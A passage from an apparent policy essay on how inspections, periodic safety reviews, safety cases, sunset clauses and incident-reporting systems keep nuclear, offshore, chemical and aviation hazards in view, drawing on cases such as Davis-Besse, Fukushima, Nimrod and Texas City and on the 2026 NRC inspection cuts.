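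Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a dirty plant as clean. Plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and those that had polluted most made most of the cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so lack of skill cannot explain the false reports.

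Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them centrally and repeated their measurements, all in the same experiment, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. All three changes made an auditor's income depend less on pleasing the plant.

California's workplace safety agency picked some firms in hazardous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the chance of staying in business.

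Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the same researchers' next study, of a federal programme that inspected workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. They reported in 2023 that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9 per cent, and that better targeting could have prevented about twice as many. Duflo and her colleagues had also found that targeting mattered in a 2018 study in Gujarat. They roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, and average pollution hardly changed. The regulator's inspectors had already been concentrating on the worst polluters, and the visits they chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

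So inspection can change what operators do, but the number of visits matters less than where inspectors go and whom they have to please. This evidence comes from pollution and workplace injuries, which are common enough to count. No comparable experiment exists for meltdowns, and an inspector who is good at finding missing machine guards may not recognise the early signs of a rare accident.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

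In March 2002 workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the reaction, had leaked through cracked nozzles and dissolved more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the lining could have burst after another 2 to 13 months of operation, releasing cooling water into the containment building.

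The leak had shown signs for years. From 1999, workers had to replace clogged air filters every day or two, and the filters contained rust. They repeatedly cleaned boric acid off the air coolers. The operator knew that acid had built up on the lid, but didn't remove all of it and postponed cutting larger openings for inspecting the lid. The Department of Energy's *Briefing Notes* (2003) list deferred maintenance as a primary cause of the corrosion.

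NRC staff knew about many of these symptoms and about deposits on the lid, but did not connect them. The GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer and had therefore inspected it less and asked fewer questions. The operator also gave the NRC false information, and in 2006 it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for doing so.

The NRC also had a chance to stop the reactor. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in similar nozzles, NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. The operator wanted to wait until its spring refuelling, and the agency settled on a shutdown in mid-February. Its inspector general found that the agency had made this decision largely to limit the operator's costs. He also found that managers had in effect demanded proof of danger, when the law required the operator to provide reasonable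 assurance of safety.

The NRC had inspectors on site with full access, and its commissioners could not be fired at will. Its inspectors failed to recognise an unfamiliar kind of damage, and its managers hesitated to use a power they had. Both mistakes are easier to make at a plant with a good record.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) also stationed inspectors at the country's nuclear plants. But it belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Its officials changed posts every two or three years, often before they had learned much about reactors, and could hope for a job with a power company when they retired.

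A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the nuclear industry had captured its regulators, meaning that they had come to serve the industry they oversaw. This can happen without bribery. Staff at NISA, the nuclear regulator, knew less than the engineers at Tepco, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, so they relied on Tepco to tell them which dangers were realistic. In 1993, a government panel considering whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power had asked the companies to draft the reasons for not requiring it.

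By 2006 both NISA and Tepco understood that a tsunami high enough to reach the reactor buildings could cut off all power, but NISA did not order the company to act. In 2008 Tepco's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. The company reported this to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

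An earlier case had shown that reporting problems to NISA could expose the person who reported them. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected Tepco's reactors told the government that the company had hidden cracks. Officials gave Tepco information that identified him and took two years to make the matter public.

NISA's failure lasted too long to be a single misjudgement, although hindsight makes it easy for investigators to pick out the one warning that mattered from the many that did not. Its quick rotation of staff also shows the drawback of the American remedy for overfamiliar inspectors. Moving inspectors often may stop them befriending the operator, but it can leave them unable to challenge the operator's calculations. In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a commission outside the economy ministry and barred its staff in principle from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

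### The American overhaul

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its rules and set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. According to Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, the aim is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 had already required the agency to make its inspections more efficient.

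In a letter to the NRC published in September, two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, wrote that the agency's regulatory overhaul covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable with fixed thresholds. Hale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that another would rewrite the licensing and oversight rules for both existing and new plants. In November the agency also narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to matters such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

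Inspection has already changed. Since 2000 every plant has received a standard minimum of inspection under a system called the Reactor Oversight Process. In February 2026 the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed these cuts for a typical site with two reactors:

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
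| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −36% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Fault correction, event follow-up and performance data | 327 | 165 | −49% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved the plan on 25 March with two important changes. They kept a team inspection of how well operators find and correct their own faults, which the staff had wanted to abolish, but made it smaller and scheduled it every three years. They also cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed. The staff wanted to replace 280 hours a year with an annual inspection of 175 hours, but the commissioners decided to hold that inspection every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves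 Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) attributes this change to the chairman, Ho Nieh, who argued that other inspections could sample engineering work.

The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a problem. Inspectors now generally write up a fault as a finding only if it had an actual impact, such as making a safety system unavailable. A fault that reduces a safety margin but leaves the system able to work counts as minor. The operator still has to correct it, but the public inspection report usually won't list it as a finding. The damage to the shuttle's O-rings before the *Challenger* accident was this kind of loss of margin. Under the old threshold, inspectors would at least have left a public record of such faults for later inspectors.

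### Too many rules, or too few inspectors?

Reformers argue that the NRC kept adding rules and inspections after these had stopped making plants much safer. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* notes that inspection peaked at nearly 2,400 hours a year per site between 2007 and 2012, well after plants had begun to improve. Excessive regulation also harms people if it leads companies to burn coal instead of building reactors. The executive order criticises the NRC because only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial service, although costs and weak demand for electricity also stopped many projects.

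The staff's evidence is better than a clean accident record. Events that could have been steps towards core damage fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years, and sudden reactor shutdowns roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise. Operators had replaced equipment, improved maintenance and added backup pumps and generators after Fukushima. The staff also found that some inspections rarely turned up anything significant. The Gujarat and federal workplace studies suggest that inspectors do more good when they can choose where to look, and the new programme gives them more choice. But those studies compared ways of using a given number of inspections, so they do not show that an agency can cut its hours by 38 per cent without harm.

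Critics reply that operators improved while the NRC was inspecting them more heavily, so their record doesn't show how they would perform with less inspection. The number of findings also depends on how hard inspectors look. It reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and then rose again. The staff recognised this and relied more on shutdowns and accident precursors. Shutdowns are hard to miss, but a hidden weakness counts as a precursor only after someone finds it. The hole at Davis-Besse went uncounted for years. The staff also plan to reduce the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing a survey and the industry's good performance.

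Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, defended inspections that find little. He argued that engineering inspectors look for equipment close to failing, so their findings seem unimportant until an accident, when the equipment is needed. He and Crowell supported most of the cuts but wanted engineering inspections to remain annual. The staff's own list of the cuts' drawbacks includes missing hidden faults and noticing a plant's decline later.

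The agency has also lost staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) found a net loss of about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, from a workforce of fewer than 3,000. Congress had given the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used neither, and it had awarded performance bonuses to only 18 people. The commissioners have told managers to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing". Crowell recalled that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants at the expense of those already running.

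Commissioners now have less protection from dismissal as well. On 12 June 2025 Commissioner Christopher Hanson voted to let resident inspectors stay at a plant for ten years, and the next day the president fired him without giving a cause. A year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) interprets the ruling as covering the NRC too. According to Clark, Cheuk and Farah's *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, and through the president to voters.

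In *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Jud Mathews argues that a nuclear accident is now more likely unless companies, insurers, Congress and the NRC compensate for the agency's loss of independence. His reasoning is plausible, because a president who wants reactors quickly can now fire a commissioner who resists. But he doesn't estimate the added risk, and protection from dismissal did not prevent the mistakes at Davis-Besse. The NRC also still has a legal duty to ensure adequate protection of the public, which courts can enforce. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which supports faster licensing and a more consistent NRC, shares part of his concern and warns against damaging public confidence in the agency's independent oversight.

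Nobody yet knows whether or how the overhaul has affected the safety of American reactors, and the accident record will not show this soon. If each of about 94 reactors had a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage in a year, the fleet would have a 95 per cent chance of going ten years without any. If the overhaul doubled the risk, that chance would still be 91 per cent.

An answer will have to come from smaller faults, and fewer inspectors will be looking for them. The NRC introduced its previous engineering inspections in 2023 and was due to review their effectiveness after the first four-year cycle, but the commissioners suspended that review. They want the new inspections reviewed two years after they begin, and the staff aim to finish a wider assessment by December 2028. Murray and Kaptur asked which results would make the agency restore a requirement it had removed. The commissioners' March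 decision allows more inspection after "a significant decline in safety performance", but does not define such a decline.

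## Does making operators re-justify their licences work?

An inspector who suspects a hidden fault usually has to argue for interrupting a plant that already has permission to run, as NRC staff did at Davis-Besse. Periodic renewal shifts the burden of proof to the operator, who has to show by a date fixed years in advance that the plant is still safe enough to run. An operator that does nothing loses its permission or breaks the law. The deadline applies even after years without incidents, as it does for the Dutch dikes.

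Legislators have also given expiry dates to safety programmes themselves. The burden then falls on whoever wants to keep the programme.

### The ten-yearly nuclear review

Most countries with nuclear power stations require a periodic safety review, a full reassessment of whether a plant is still safe enough to run, normally every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the usual method in a 2013 guide, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants*. The operator and the regulator first agree which standards the review will apply and set a cut-off date, after which changes to those standards don't affect the review.

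The operator then examines 14 "safety factors". Four concern the plant's design, its actual condition, its ageing, and whether safety equipment would still work in the heat and steam of an accident. Three are analyses, of which one follows specified accidents step by step, one estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core, and one covers hazards such as fire and flooding. The other seven are the plant's safety record, lessons from other plants and research, management and safety culture, procedures, human factors, emergency planning, and the plant's radiological effect on its surroundings.

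For each factor, the operator compares the plant with current standards as well as those that applied when it was built, so a plant that fully complies with its original licence can still fall short of current standards. This offers some protection against the normalisation of deviance, because engineers who have got used to an old weakness must assess it against a standard written by people who aren't used to it.

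Next, the operator ranks the shortfalls by how much they matter for safety. It must deal with any immediate danger without waiting for the review to end. It then considers the remaining findings together, since several minor weaknesses can add up to a serious one. The operator proposes improvements and a timetable, and must justify any shortfall it wants to leave uncorrected. The regulator decides whether the plant can run until the next review, and on what conditions. The IAEA has sent a draft revision of the guide, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, to its member states for comment.

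### Twenty French reactors at forty

France has 20 reactors of about 1,300 megawatts each, which started up in the 1980s and early 1990s. The government authorises reactors for an unlimited period, but each one undergoes an in-depth review every ten years, as the nuclear regulator explained when it ruled on an older series (ASN, 2021). EDF, the state-owned company that runs the reactors, says in its *Rapport annuel sur la mise en œuvre des prescriptions du 4e réexamen* (2026) that the review is meant to check that the plant complies with its rules, including control of ageing, and to update the assessment of its risks.

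The fourth review matters most, because the designers of some equipment assumed 40 years of operation. World Nuclear News' *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years* reports that EDF must now redo those design studies or replace the equipment. EDF first studied questions common to all 20 reactors, and the regulator checked the results from 2021 to 2024. After two public consultations, the regulator set its conditions on 1 July 2025. The regulator, now called ASNR, expected the modifications to begin at the Paluel 1 reactor in early 2026 (ASNR, 2025). Studying the reactors together saves effort, but a mistake in a shared study could affect all 20.

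French operators have to bring old reactors closer to the safety level of the newest ones. For this series, that includes adding ways to spread and cool a molten core before it eats through the concrete beneath it, and extra cooling for the pools that hold spent fuel. EDF must also finish the "hardened safety core", equipment meant to keep working through an extreme earthquake or flood. Reuters' *EDF to Spend Estimated $7 Billion on Extending Life of Nuclear Plants* (2025) puts the cost at €6 billion, or about €300 million a reactor. The French Court of Auditors estimates that keeping the fleet of 57 reactors going will cost more than €100 billion between 2014 and 2035, according to Energy Market Price's *The maintenance of the EDF fleet will exceed 100 billion euros* (2025).

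Few regulators could have obtained upgrades on this scale for reactors that had never had a serious accident. But the process is slow. France defined the hardened safety core after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and ASNR expects it to be completed during the fourth review, at least 15 years later. The regulator also couldn't realistically refuse to let all 20 reactors keep running, because together they can generate about 26 gigawatts. Its practical power lies in the work it requires and the deadlines it sets. For the older series, it required EDF to report publicly each year on its progress and on whether EDF and its contractors have the capacity to finish on time, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator approves 50-year operation of 900 MWe reactors*.

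A review can still close a plant indirectly. The Swiss company BKW decided in 2013 to shut its Mühleberg reactor in 2019, partly because of the cost and uncertainty of the upgrades it would need to run longer.

A review can miss the main danger, as happened in Japan. On 7 February 2011 the country's nuclear regulator, NISA, approved ten more years of operation for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, which was about to turn 40. The review concentrated on whether ageing equipment would last rather than on how high a tsunami could reach, and the reactor melted down the following month.

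### The American alternative

American reactor licences expire after 40 years and can then be renewed for 20 years at a time. But renewal covers much less than a French review. The NRC examines the plant's environmental effects and how the operator will manage the ageing of long-lived parts such as the reactor vessel. It otherwise assumes that the existing licence is sound, because its inspectors have overseen the plant throughout.

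EPRI's *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)*, a page from the electricity industry's research institute, reports that the NRC concluded its existing process already achieves the aims of a periodic review. On this view, a regulator should deal with a weakness when it learns of it, rather than wait for a ten-year review. Stable requirements also let companies plan, and keep them from spending heavily on changes that barely reduce risk. Unless a change is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must generally show that a new standard would make an existing plant substantially safer, and that the gain justifies the cost, before imposing it.

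A reactor operator that applies for renewal at least five years before its licence expires can keep running past the expiry date until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides. Indian Point 2 ran for almost five years after its original licence expired under this rule. The NRC appears never to have refused a completed renewal application on safety grounds.

The case for a ten-yearly review is that regulators who rely on continuous oversight deal with problems one at a time, and may never consider whether the whole plant would be acceptable if somebody proposed it today. In the US, the NRC holds no full periodic review because it considers its continuous oversight sufficient. That argument depends on the oversight remaining thorough, and the NRC is weakening it by cutting its standard inspections by more than a third.

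### Offshore safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases the basis of offshore regulation after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988. Workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed one of its safety valves. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to test whether a platform was safe.

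Cullen recommended in 1990 that each operator should identify what could cause a major accident on its own platform and show that it had controlled the risk. Regulations of 1992 made it illegal to run a platform without such a safety case, accepted by the regulator. Under this system, the people who know the platform best can look for dangers that the rule-writers didn't think of, which an inspector with a checklist would not look for.

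At first, operators had to resubmit the case every three years. Since 2006 an accepted case has lasted for the life of the platform, although the operator must review it at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. This saves paperwork, but the regulator no longer has to decide at fixed intervals whether to accept the whole case again.

No British platform has had a comparable disaster in the 38 years since Piper Alpha, but that is only weak evidence that safety cases work. Other changes may have helped too, such as the emergency shutdown valves that the government required on pipelines in 1989.

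### A safety case that assumed its conclusion

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a very hot duct had probably ignited escaping fuel. The design flaw dated from 1969, and later modifications had made it worse.

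The fleet already had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It was the best chance in decades to find the flaw. But Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE left open about 40 per cent of the hazards it had identified, left another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ failed to check the work properly.

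The document rated a fuel leak as "improbable", which meant it might happen to one aircraft in the life of the fleet. RAF investigators later counted an average of about 40 leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. Its writers could have found this in the maintenance records. They had started by taking the clean accident record as proof of safety, but a safety case is supposed to test whether the system is safe without relying on that record.

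Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them risk cases, making them short, and having the people who operate the equipment write them where possible. In 2011 the engineer Nancy Leveson argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is. She recommended that they look instead for ways it could be unsafe. Repeated renewal may not correct this bias, because people writing a new safety case can copy from the last one accepted.

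### The chemical security programme lapses

From 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme to stop terrorists from stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. By 2023 it covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. Each site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. Employees with access to sensitive areas had to pass a check against the government's terrorist watchlist.

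Congress had given the programme a sunset clause, an expiry date meant to make legislators reconsider whether a law works. But Congress had already extended the programme four times, as HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* notes, and in 2023 legislators again did little to reconsider it. In the House debate, one member called the renewal a "date-change bill" and hoped that the committee would improve the programme afterwards (Congressional Record, 2023).

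The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two more years. Senator Rand Paul then blocked a quick vote in the Senate, which left for its summer recess, and the programme ended on 28 July 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), Paul objected that the rules burdened businesses, kept out new competitors and partly duplicated other federal programmes. An audit had found some overlap, but also gaps. In Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, Paul predicted that "nobody will notice", because companies would not tear down fences they had already built. The industry's main associations wanted to keep the programme.

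The government cancelled its inspections and moved about 100 inspectors to a voluntary advice scheme, which then shrank too. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that active staff supporting chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year and most on-site assessments had stopped.

Companies and officials told GAO that they most missed the watchlist checks, which companies cannot do for themselves. The programme had been checking about 500,000 people continuously. Over its lifetime it identified only 13 people on the watchlist, and a listed person may have no plan to attack anything, but the checks cost only roughly $500,000 a year, or about a dollar per person.

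Paul's prediction is now very hard to test. The responsible agency has not assessed the effects of the lapse, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that auditors could use. It also lacks the power to collect the information needed to identify high-risk sites. Three years without an attack would prove little. GAO recommended voluntary watchlist checks, but the department rejected the idea. GAO also dropped an earlier recommendation for improving the programme from its priority list because the law behind it had expired (*Priority Open Recommendations*, 2025).

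### The pandemic law

Sunset clauses worked better, for a time, in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, which established much of the federal system for health emergencies. Congress used each renewal to apply what it had learned. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) describes how the 2013 renewal added provisions for children after H1N1 influenza, and the 2019 renewal added provisions for infectious disease programmes after outbreaks of Ebola and Zika.

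Many provisions expired in September 2023, and Congress has not passed a full renewal since. Axios (2024) blamed a series of government funding deadlines and disagreements over issues such as drug shortages. In December 2024 legislators included a renewal in a draft spending bill, then dropped it from the final version.

This lapse did less immediate damage than the chemical one. Most of the expired provisions only authorised spending, and Congress can fund a programme without a current authorisation, as it did for the state and hospital preparedness grants. Seven provisions had true expiry dates, including powers to reassign state and local health workers during an emergency and to hire emergency medical staff quickly. Congress has kept these in force with temporary extensions, which now end on 31 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions*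 (2026).

On 24 November 2026 two House members introduced another renewal bill, as U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) announced. The current Congress ends less than six weeks after that date, and unfinished bills expire with it. A separate 2022 law adopted some lessons from COVID-19, but the full review that should have followed the pandemic is more than three years late.

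### Who has to act

| Arrangement | What comes up for review | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| French reactor | The plant's safety, every ten years | The operator breaks the law, but the licence has no end date |
| American reactor | The licence, after 40 years and then every 20 | The reactor has to close |
| British offshore platform | The safety case, at least every five years | The operator breaks the law |
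| American chemical security programme | The programme's legal authority | The safeguard ended in July 2023 |
| Seven American pandemic provisions | The provisions themselves | They end on 31 December 2026 |

An operator whose licence is about to expire has a great deal of money at stake and will prepare its application years ahead. Renewing a safeguard that is about to expire depends on busy legislators, who get little credit from voters for prevention. In a quiet period, delay favours safety when a licence is expiring but works against it when a safeguard is. Broad support does not remove this danger, since the chemical programme lapsed despite the backing of the industry it regulated and nearly every member of the House.

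The United States is now using the second design more widely. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to put expiry dates on many energy regulations, with extensions of up to five years at a time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity and gas, set 5 December 2026 as the expiry date for a group of its rules, then partly withdrew that decision. Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026) suggests that a new version, which went to the White House for review in November, may extend some of the dates.

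There is a reasonable case for sunset clauses, because rules do outlive their purpose and officials seldom abolish their own programmes. Congress could keep a fixed review date but let the safeguard continue unless legislators passed a law to end it. The agency would have to publish evidence of whether the safeguard works. Under that arrangement, Senator Paul would have needed a majority to end the chemical programme.

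## Do standing duties to report keep small warnings in view?

If a plant is reviewed only every ten years, managers may hear nothing alarming about it for a long time between reviews. Governments use standing reporting duties to fill that gap. If people report stuck valves and near misses as they happen, managers and regulators have something to examine in years without accidents, as Naval Reactors does with its reports of blown fuses.

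An accident in 1974 showed why such reports have to reach people outside the organization where they are made. On 1 December, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

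In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant where workers later found the hole in the reactor lid. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake after a similar valve failure, and about half the core melted.

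### Compulsory and confidential reports

American nuclear companies must report certain events to their regulator, while people in aviation can choose to report to an agency that doesn't regulate them.

| | Nuclear event reports | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The company holding the reactor licence | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others |
| Who receives reports | The NRC | NASA |
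| Deadline | First notice of urgent events within hours, full report within 60 days | 10 days, to qualify for protection from penalties |
| Protection | No immunity, but often leniency for faults the company finds and fixes | Confidentiality, and usually no penalty for an accidental violation |
| Warnings to others | NRC notices, and bulletins that operators must answer | Alerts to whoever could fix the problem |
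| Yearly volume | A few hundred full reports | 106,087 in 2023 |

The nuclear rule, eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, covers events such as the failure of a safety system or a shutdown that the licence required. The company must explain the cause, assess how serious the event could have been, list similar events at the plant and describe its remedy. The NRC publishes the reports, so other operators can check whether they have the same fault.

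The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own reporting programme in 1975. It handed the job to NASA the next year because it realised people would not trust an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still record a violation, but it does not fine the person or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and they reported it in time. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

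Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name and destroys the original report. This protects people well, but nobody can ask the reporter new questions afterwards.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA removes identifying details and sends an alert to an organisation that could correct the hazard. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross after an alert about confusing markings. NASA cannot order such changes. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

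NASA credits the reports with helping to shape several safety practices, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same 50 years for many other reasons, including better aircraft and collision warning equipment.

### When a near miss looks like a success

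A report helps only if its readers recognize the danger it describes. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the fictional manager of a space mission. Every participant read about the same risky decisions, but in one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only good luck kept a problem from ruining it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

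In a second set of experiments, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. They all received data on the risk of failure, but Dillon and Tinsley told only some that the rover had survived earlier storms. Those participants were more likely to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made the danger feel smaller, even though people could still calculate the same statistical risk.

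Part of that shift could be reasonable, since a rover that keeps surviving storms may be tougher than its designers thought. But that reason cannot explain the first experiment, in which participants knew that luck had saved the mission and still gave the manager credit.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people hear about it. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported experiments on hurricane evacuation, cruises during hurricane season and deep-water drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions if they saw it as one that had almost happened.

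Some evidence from outside the laboratory points to the same difference. In a 2016 study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses in which the danger was less obvious. Institutions could therefore use reporting forms to ask what would have happened with slightly worse luck, and which safeguard, if any, prevented it.

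### What the accident pyramid leaves out

Many reporting systems are based on an idea from the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich. In 1931 he estimated from insurance and company records that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Later writers drew this as a pyramid, and NASA (2016) has used a version to explain what its aviation reporting system collects. Heinrich's records no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio.

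Even if the ratio were right, reducing minor injuries would prevent disasters only if the two had the same causes. A handrail, for example, prevents falls but doesn't affect the pressure inside a distillation tower.

BP's managers judged safety largely by injuries, and in 2004 the company's Texas City refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history. But federal investigators found that leaks and other releases there had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded, killing 15 people. The tower's pressure and liquid level had also been abnormally high in most of the unit's start-ups over the previous five years, but the refinery had not investigated these warnings as near misses.

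When the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, company executives were aboard partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work.

Two disasters are too few to show how often low injury rates precede disasters, and the broader evidence is mixed. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found in 1998 that in Finnish construction, years with fewer reported accidents tended to have more deaths, a correlation of about −0.8. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found the opposite in 2018 in records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments, where less serious injuries helped predict deaths. Many fatal mining accidents involve vehicles or machinery that also cause lesser injuries, so a pyramid is more plausible there than in a refinery.

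Defenders of tracking precursors reply that companies should count events that could lead to the disaster they fear. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for refineries and chemical plants with its own pyramid. Large releases of dangerous material are at the top, followed by smaller releases. Below those are cases where safety equipment had to activate, and lapses in maintenance or procedures.

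The NRC analyzes its event reports more exactly. Its analysts calculate the probability that an event would have gone on to damage the reactor core, given the equipment that failed. They count the event as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million. A failed backup generator can therefore matter far more than a worker's broken ankle. However, the method works only for accidents that engineers know how to model.

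### When fewer reports are bad news

The number of reports, R, is the number of reportable events, E, multiplied by the share that people report, q:

R = E × q.

The number of reports (R) can fall because there are fewer events (E) or because people report a smaller share of them (q). To tell which, an organisation needs a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Suppose radar records 100 cases in which aircraft came too close together, and controllers report 80 of them. The next year they report 40. If radar recorded 50 cases that year, the airspace has become safer and controllers are still reporting 80% of cases. If it recorded 100 again, the reporting rate has dropped to 40%.

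Fear of punishment can reduce q drastically. Before 2001, Danish controllers who reported their own mistakes risked prosecution and newspaper coverage. A new law then required them to report but promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Denmark's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. An increase that large must have come mainly from more complete reporting rather than more incidents.

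A low count may even be a sign of a badly run organisation. Tahira Probst and colleagues compared medical records with official injury logs at American construction companies in 2008. Companies with a poor safety climate had failed to record 81 per cent of the injuries they should have, compared with 47 per cent at companies with a good one. Such under-reporting might explain some of the Finnish result, because a death is much harder to hide than a sprain.

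A high number of reports can be just as misleading. Transocean, which owned *Deepwater Horizon*, wanted workers to fill in cards describing safe and unsafe behaviour they had seen. Consultants who surveyed the crew weeks before the explosion found that many workers made entries up. A quota for reports encourages workers to invent them, and managers may then take the completed cards as evidence of vigilance.

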